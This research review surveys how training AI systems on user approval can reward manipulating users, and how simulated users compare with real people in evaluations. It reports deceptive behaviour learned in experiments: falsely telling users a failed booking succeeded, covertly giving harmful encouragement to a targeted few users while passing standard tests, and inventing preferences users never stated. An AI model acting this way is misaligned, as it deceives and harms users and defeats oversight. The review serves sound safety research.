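A system rewarded for satisfying users can increase its reward by giving them what they want or by changing what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user, Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If training rewards the assistant for her future satisfaction, it may learn that easing her worries about her health earns more reward than holding her to her resolution, and she may end up content with the habits she had asked it to help her avoid.

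Most training methods assume a single, fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues let it depend on the person's state of mind at time $t$, written $\theta_t$, which the system's own actions can alter. The designer then has to choose whose judgment counts. Two natural choices are the person at each moment and the person at the start:

$$U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_{t} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), \qquad U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

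Here $s_t$ is the situation and $a_t$ is the system's action. In one of the paper's examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob objects at first, and the first exposure earns a reward of −100, but it also turns him into a believer, so each later exposure earns +100. Over three rounds the total is +100. If leaving Bob alone earns 0, a system that maximizes real-time reward will convert him.

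Using Bob's initial preferences avoids this only if he starts out as a sceptic. If he already believes the theories, the system will keep him believing them. Following initial preferences can also make a user miserable. Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A system that follows his initial preferences will push him to become a poet and to remain one.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a cost in each.

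| Objective | What the system maximizes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Satisfaction at each moment, as the person judges it then | Influence pays whenever it makes the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The whole period, as the person judges it at the end | Early objections count for nothing once the system has won the person over |
| Initial reward | The whole period, as the person judges it at the start | Can lock in old preferences or make the person unhappy |
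| Natural shifts | Satisfaction as the person would have judged it without the system | Gives up on helping people to improve on that path, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, without changing how preferences develop | May leave the system with almost nothing it can do |
| Myopic reward | Satisfaction in the next moment only | Makes the system less capable and still favours clickbait |
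| Privileged reward | Satisfaction by one chosen set of "correct" preferences | Someone has to choose them, and the system may still push the person away from them |
| Unambiguous benefit | Gains that leave the person no worse off by any of their possible preferences than if the system did nothing | Often allows only inaction |

Shortening the period over which the system counts rewards does not reliably prevent harmful influence. It rules out schemes like Bob's conversion, which increase reward only from the third round. But clickbait increases reward immediately, and only a system that counts later rewards can take the resulting loss of trust into account. A longer period carries a different risk. For a simple class of cases, Carroll and colleagues prove that if people are easier to satisfy on average after being influenced, a system that maximizes real-time reward over a long enough period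 will always influence them. Training on whole conversations, which helps a model learn when a question is useful, therefore also gives it more time to gain reward by influencing the user.

The formulas also don't distinguish good influence from bad. An example in which Bob dreads piano lessons at first and later loves them can have exactly the same numbers as the one about conspiracy theories. These examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show that it often does. Better inference alone won't remove the difficulty, because it remains even if the system knows the person's preferences perfectly.

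### What training on approval taught a model

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether such incentives produce manipulation. They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed out of the user's sight. Users tended to react badly to news of an error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when users wanted that encouragement.

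The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated therapy users give positive feedback on harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background and gave them harmful encouragement, while it gave everyone else sensible advice. General tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. An average over all users would also look fine, and the few users who were harmed would give positive feedback.

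Two safeguards worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety training, even when it made up three-quarters of the data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on standard tests. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about the ticket but learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

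The susceptible users were invented, the conversations lasted one or two turns, and the models are now old. However, the GPT-4o update later showed that approval ratings can help push a widely used model towards flattery, though OpenAI's account does not suggest that the model singled out vulnerable people. Researchers have since studied real participants. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The experiments measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from whether it changes people's beliefs and actions, because failed and successful attempts call for different precautions.

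*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports personalization but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually turns its own commercial or political aims into wishes that the user seems to hold.

### The harm of adapting too little

A model could avoid many of these harms by adapting less to the user, but that would bring back the problem of serving an average person. OpenAI noted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default could suit them all.

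Efforts to reduce sycophancy can also make a model resist valid corrections. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) therefore separately measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user offers no new information and how often it corrects a wrong answer when the user supplies evidence. A model that never changed its answers would score perfectly on the first measure but fail every case on the second.

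Models can become sycophantic over the course of a conversation. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models on 390 scenarios, in each of which a simulated user sent five messages. The share of scenarios in which a model was sycophantic ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 94% of the failures came after the first reply. These rates are probably higher than in everyday use because of how the researchers chose the scenarios. They wrote two versions of each one, and if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one version, they kept that version. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was also one of the eight models tested, so its rate of 42.3% may be inflated the most.

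An instruction to put accuracy first sharply reduced sycophancy in all eight models. But in 110 further scenarios, the same instruction made the models more likely to ignore or distort what users had said about themselves, which a test of sycophancy alone would have missed. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophancy fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, while these other failures rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. For GPT-6 Astra, sycophancy fell from 27.4% to 3.1%, while the other failures rose from 0.9% to 15.5%.

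In a longer instruction, the researchers then told the models to be firm about facts and to show warmth in proportion to what the user had shared. With this instruction, sycophancy fell to 24.9% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.2% for GPT-6 Astra, and none of the four models tested failed more than two of the 110 other scenarios. The researchers had tuned the instruction to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well for users and situations those rules don't cover.

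## Can simulated users stand in for real people in this research?

Most studies of adaptation have a language model play the user, mainly because hiring people is expensive. Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 conversations to see how models handle a request given in parts. If a person had spent ten minutes on each, at $12 an hour, their time alone would have cost about $400,000. A simulated user can also repeat the same conversation many times, while a person who has seen the first draft can't react to it afresh. And researchers know what a simulated user wants because they wrote it down. If a real person like the party organiser accepts a draft invitation, they can't be sure whether she likes it or is just tired of asking for changes.

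These advantages matter little if simulated users react to drafts very differently from people, because an assistant could then learn to satisfy preferences that real users don't have.

### How researchers build a simulated user

The appendix to the CAPE study shows the usual parts. Bose and colleagues set up their users as follows:

1. Each user has a background and a few preferences, rated from 1 to 5. One user is a maker of stringed instruments from Kraków. When he reads about a medical case, he wants the symptoms grouped into recognisable patterns, at a pace he controls.
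2. A language model receives this profile and plays the person. Its instructions are to answer in one or two sentences, volunteer nothing, and claim no strong preference about things unrelated to the profile.
3. For each question, the model notes which preference the question concerns and then writes a reply.
4. When the assistant has written its final answer, a judge (GPT-4.1) reads the profile and grades the fit with each preference from 0 to 5. Preferences that matter more to the user count for more in the total.

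The simulated user and the judge use the same list of preferences. The judge therefore doesn't penalize an answer that would annoy a real reader for a reason not on the list, and it can't account for a preference that a user discovers halfway through the conversation.

### The same editing task with people and with GPT-4o

In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (June 2026) tested whether a simulated experiment leads to the same conclusion as one with people. They simplified PRELUDE, the framework in which an assistant learns from a user's edits. GPT-4o summarised Wikipedia articles, and the user revised each summary to suit an audience, such as children watching television or busy managers. One version of the assistant did not learn from the edits, another saw the user's last five edits, and a third kept a running list of inferred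 preferences.

In the simulation, GPT-4o also played the user, across 20 articles. For the human experiment, the researchers recruited 76 people and gave each of them ten summaries. Of the 64 who finished, they excluded 18 who took less than five minutes and another 16 who left the first summary unchanged. The remaining 30 people formed three groups of 8 to 13, one for each version of the assistant.

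After a single edit from a simulated user, both learning methods beat the assistant that learned nothing, but they didn't improve after that. With people, showing the assistant past edits brought no significant improvement. The running list did, but everyone in that group seemed to be just cutting sentences, so Gröner and Chiou don't trust the result. They conclude that learning didn't benefit people, which contradicts the simulation. But the groups were so small that the researchers could easily have missed a modest benefit.

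GPT-4o's edits were more extreme and more consistent than people's, so they were easier to learn from. Its texts for children averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for people's. People often deleted sentences without rewording the rest. The assistant recorded that one user had "shortened the summary significantly" but didn't record a target length, and its later summaries were no shorter.

The human results also cast doubt on edits as a measure of satisfaction. People's ratings of the summaries correlated only weakly with how little they edited them (0.37 on the study's main measure of similarity). Someone might leave a summary unchanged because they liked it or because they didn't want to make the effort to edit it.

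Gröner and Chiou also discuss Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues' objection to the whole setup, that editing a ready draft differs from writing one's own. The draft influences the editor, who may settle for the first acceptable version. The party organiser might leave in a phrase she would never have written, and the assistant would then treat it as her style. The participants tended only to cut text, which supports this objection. Asking people to write everything themselves would give better evidence of their style, but it would also remove the reason for having an assistant.

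### An easier partner than most people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, made a much larger comparison. They took 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and had 451 people play the customers that a language model normally plays. They then compared these people with 31 simulated users. If a behaviour has rate $M$ in the simulation and $H$ among people, the similarity score is

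$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

Short messages made up 29.0% of people's turns but only 1.0% of GPT-4o's when it simulated a user, for a similarity score of about 7. Polite messages made up 15.3% of people's turns and 49.0% of GPT-4o's, for a score of about 48. An overall index combines scores like these with measures of task success and of how users rate the agent. The best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on this index, while one group of people scored 92.7 when compared with another.

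Simulated customers tended to give all their details at once and to try another approach when something went wrong, whereas people complained. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Better instructions did not easily fix these differences. When the researchers wrote a prompt based on their findings, some of GPT-5 mini's behaviour became more human, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

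The result also depends on which people the simulated user is meant to represent. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that the same agent's success on τ-bench's retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending only on which model played the customer. They then chose 18 tasks on which simulated users averaged a 50% success rate. American speakers of Standard American English averaged almost the same, 50.6%, but speakers of African American Vernacular English averaged only 39.4%.

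Simulated users can match the average success rate with real people while overestimating success on some tasks and underestimating it on others. On tasks that the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants. Some of that difference comes from how the researchers selected the tasks. An agent that solves a task one time in five will still fail all five runs about a third of the time, so five failures can make a task look harder than it is.

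*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 real open-ended conversations with ones in which simulated users attempted the same tasks. The real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when told only to act as a human user, and 2,102 when given a persona that suited the task, such as an adult with newly diagnosed diabetes. In all three models tested with personas, the personas also widened the gap between simulated and real users in how much they revealed about themselves. Simulated users also gave far more praise. A system that has to infer preferences therefore gets much better evidence from simulated users than it would from most people.

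According to Zhou and colleagues, *SimulatorArena* (2025) found that giving simulated users profiles brought their evaluations closer to people's. A detailed profile may make a simulated user better at judging the assistant but less realistic in conversation.

### Do simulated users object to the same things?

A simulated user could push back as often as real people do but at the wrong moments. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) had GPT-6 Luna write the user's next message in 1,777 real conversations where the assistant had either challenged or endorsed one of the user's beliefs. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements, while Luna pushed back after 27.1% of each.

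Luna's objections depended mostly on whether the assistant was right, as judged by another GPT model. The table shows how often each pushed back.

| What the assistant did | Real users, assistant right | Real users, assistant wrong | Luna, assistant right | Luna, assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user's view | 19.3% | 23.8% | 21.1% | 48.8% |
| Endorsed the user's view | 7.2% | 12.2% | 16.2% | 58.1% |

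In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed that an outside observer would never see anything fall in. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna, simulating that user, explained why it was wrong.

This is a problem for tests of sycophancy, which need a user who pushes back when the assistant is right. SPINE avoids it by telling its simulated user never to concede, but few real people are that stubborn. Some models don't have this fault. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 distinguished challenges from endorsements about as well as people did, although they pushed back roughly twice as often after a challenge. Huang recommends checking this separately for each model that plays a user.

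### Models trained to act as users

Chat models learn to be helpful and orderly, which prepares them poorly to play an impatient user. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, therefore trained a model specifically to play the user. They took about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o summarise what each user was trying to achieve. Their model, UserLM-8b, learned to write the user's next message from that summary and the conversation so far, and to signal when the user would end the conversation.

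| Measure | GPT-4o as user | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of wording in opening messages | 74.4% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| Average probability of human authorship, according to an AI-text detector | 3.3% | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Accuracy in ending the conversation when the real user did (F1 score) | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| Stays in the user's role when the assistant asks for the answer | 38.9% | 94.0% | – |

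GPT-4o's score as an assistant on mathematics and coding tasks fell from 74.6% when GPT-4o simulated the user to 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score a more realistic estimate. But UserLM-8b passed on only about 76% of the information in each task, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and it often added requirements that weren't in the task. Part of the drop may therefore reflect the simulated user's mistakes, since an assistant can't reliably meet requirements it isn't given.

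UserLM-8b resembles people more closely in some tests than in others. It was the closest overall in the comparison by Liu and colleagues, although its training data and their test conversations partly came from the same collection. In customer service, it scored only 62.0 on the index of Zhou and colleagues, below GPT-4o's 71.2, and it sometimes introduced itself as the service agent. Three other models trained to imitate users or human conversation didn't close the gap either. Agents succeeded less often with these four models than with people, so a simulated user that makes the assistant fail more often isn't necessarily more realistic. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower success to the models' difficulty in following a complex role.

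*UserLM-R1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated user meant to bargain and resist manipulation. Before each reply, the model reasons about the other side's goals and updates its levels of trust, emotion, patience and participation. On 220 cases with tricks such as false urgency, its larger version scored 76.6, compared with 60.2 for the best alternative, Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, the rubrics reward spotting the trick and countering it, and many real customers fall for false urgency. The score measures skill at negotiating in character, and that skill may make the model less like an ordinary user.

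Training user models on real messages does seem to help the assistants that learn from them. When Suh and colleagues enlarged their trained user model from 14 to 32 billion parameters, the resulting assistant's win rate against the untrained assistant rose from 68.4% to 75.0% on a benchmark of real requests. Larger role-playing models brought no clear gain. The trained user model's advantage was greatest in creative writing and not significant in mathematics or coding, as one would expect if training with it mainly helps assistants handle people's preferences.

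### A simulated user that plays along

A system trained with a simulated user can also exploit that user's weaknesses. Bose and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to ask about preferences in ordinary language. The simulated users were cooperative and added a sentence or two to each answer. The model learned to claim they had said things they hadn't. It told the simulated instrument maker, "You also mentioned you prefer auditory repetition", and asked how much he would like. He replied that he wasn't sure and would leave it to the assistant.

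All five questions in that conversation relied on such inventions, and the model never asked about either of his two real preferences. A real person would probably have said "I never told you that" and begun to distrust the assistant. The simulated user didn't object, and the reward depended only on the final answer, so nothing in training discouraged the model from making things up.

For their main results, the researchers used passive simulated users, who answer briefly and volunteer nothing, so a model has less to gain from leading them on. But the questions also changed. The model now asked users to rate a named preference, which leaves little room for inventions, so the passive users may not be the only reason for there being fewer of them. These users also aren't instructed to correct false statements.

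### Can a language model grade on the user's behalf?

Zhou and colleagues asked participants to rate their own conversations with an agent, then compared these ratings with GPT-5.1's. The model's ratings were 1.11 points higher for how human the agent seemed and 0.83 points higher for willingness to use it again, on scales with three to five options. Other models' ratings were inflated in similar ways, so averaging several judges would probably not remove the bias. τ-bench's automatic check, which looks for one exact outcome, also did badly, since people considered 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful.

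Some studies report much better agreement with people. In *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026), human checks of 500 samples per measure agreed well with Gemini 3.1 Pro's grades (a kappa of at least 0.72). But the people checking the grades had not taken part in the conversations. Some of the grading rules had also served as rewards in training, so the simulated users had been trained to meet them.

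Model judges may also give higher scores to text from their own model family because it resembles what they would write. In the CAPE study, GPT-4.1 graded the answers and also wrote them for every method, so this bias should mostly cancel out. It would matter more in a comparison of models from different companies.

A judge's model family can also affect what counts as a right answer. In Huang's study, the main judge came from the same family as Luna. By its labels, real users pushed back only slightly more when a challenge was wrong (24% against 19%). When Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 144 of the challenges, the difference was larger (27% against 14%), but with so small a sample, this could be due to chance. Huang also tried two other judges for deciding whether a message was pushback. With one of them, the gap between Luna and real users nearly disappeared, so the main finding needs confirmation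 by human raters.

One precaution is to use different model families as judges in training and testing. Suh and colleagues used Qwen and Mistral models as judges during training, then had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic vote on the results. An assistant that had only learned the training judges' quirks would gain little in the test. Changing judges doesn't help with biases that all the models share, so the researchers' comparison with 283 people is stronger evidence.

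### What a trustworthy test would need

As a compromise for routine use, Zhou and colleagues suggest that researchers compare many systems with simulated users, then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. The researchers would then report whether the systems still rank in the same order. This works for tasks that fit into one session, but studying how preferences change takes longer.

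The participants would be real people with their own tasks, since someone playing a role has no reason to care how the invitation turns out. They would use the assistant over several sessions, and half of them, chosen at random, would get a version that doesn't adapt. The researchers would wait for participants to change their minds naturally instead of scripting it. They would also ask about satisfaction both immediately and some weeks later, because the organiser may love a funny draft in the evening and regret it once the neighbours have read it. Giving too much weight to immediate approval can also make an assistant overly flattering, as happened with the GPT-4o update.

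Such a study would have to be large, because few life events markedly change several preferences. The survey behind *HorizonBench* comes closest in tracking real changes over time, but no assistant had to respond to them. Jain and colleagues recorded two weeks of students' own chatbot use, but used the records to study sycophancy. CollabLLM's 201 participants worked with an adaptive assistant and rated it, but on only one document each. A study could come close to meeting all these requirements by giving participants in a survey like *HorizonBench*'s an assistant to use throughout, then asking them again a month later what they thought of its work.
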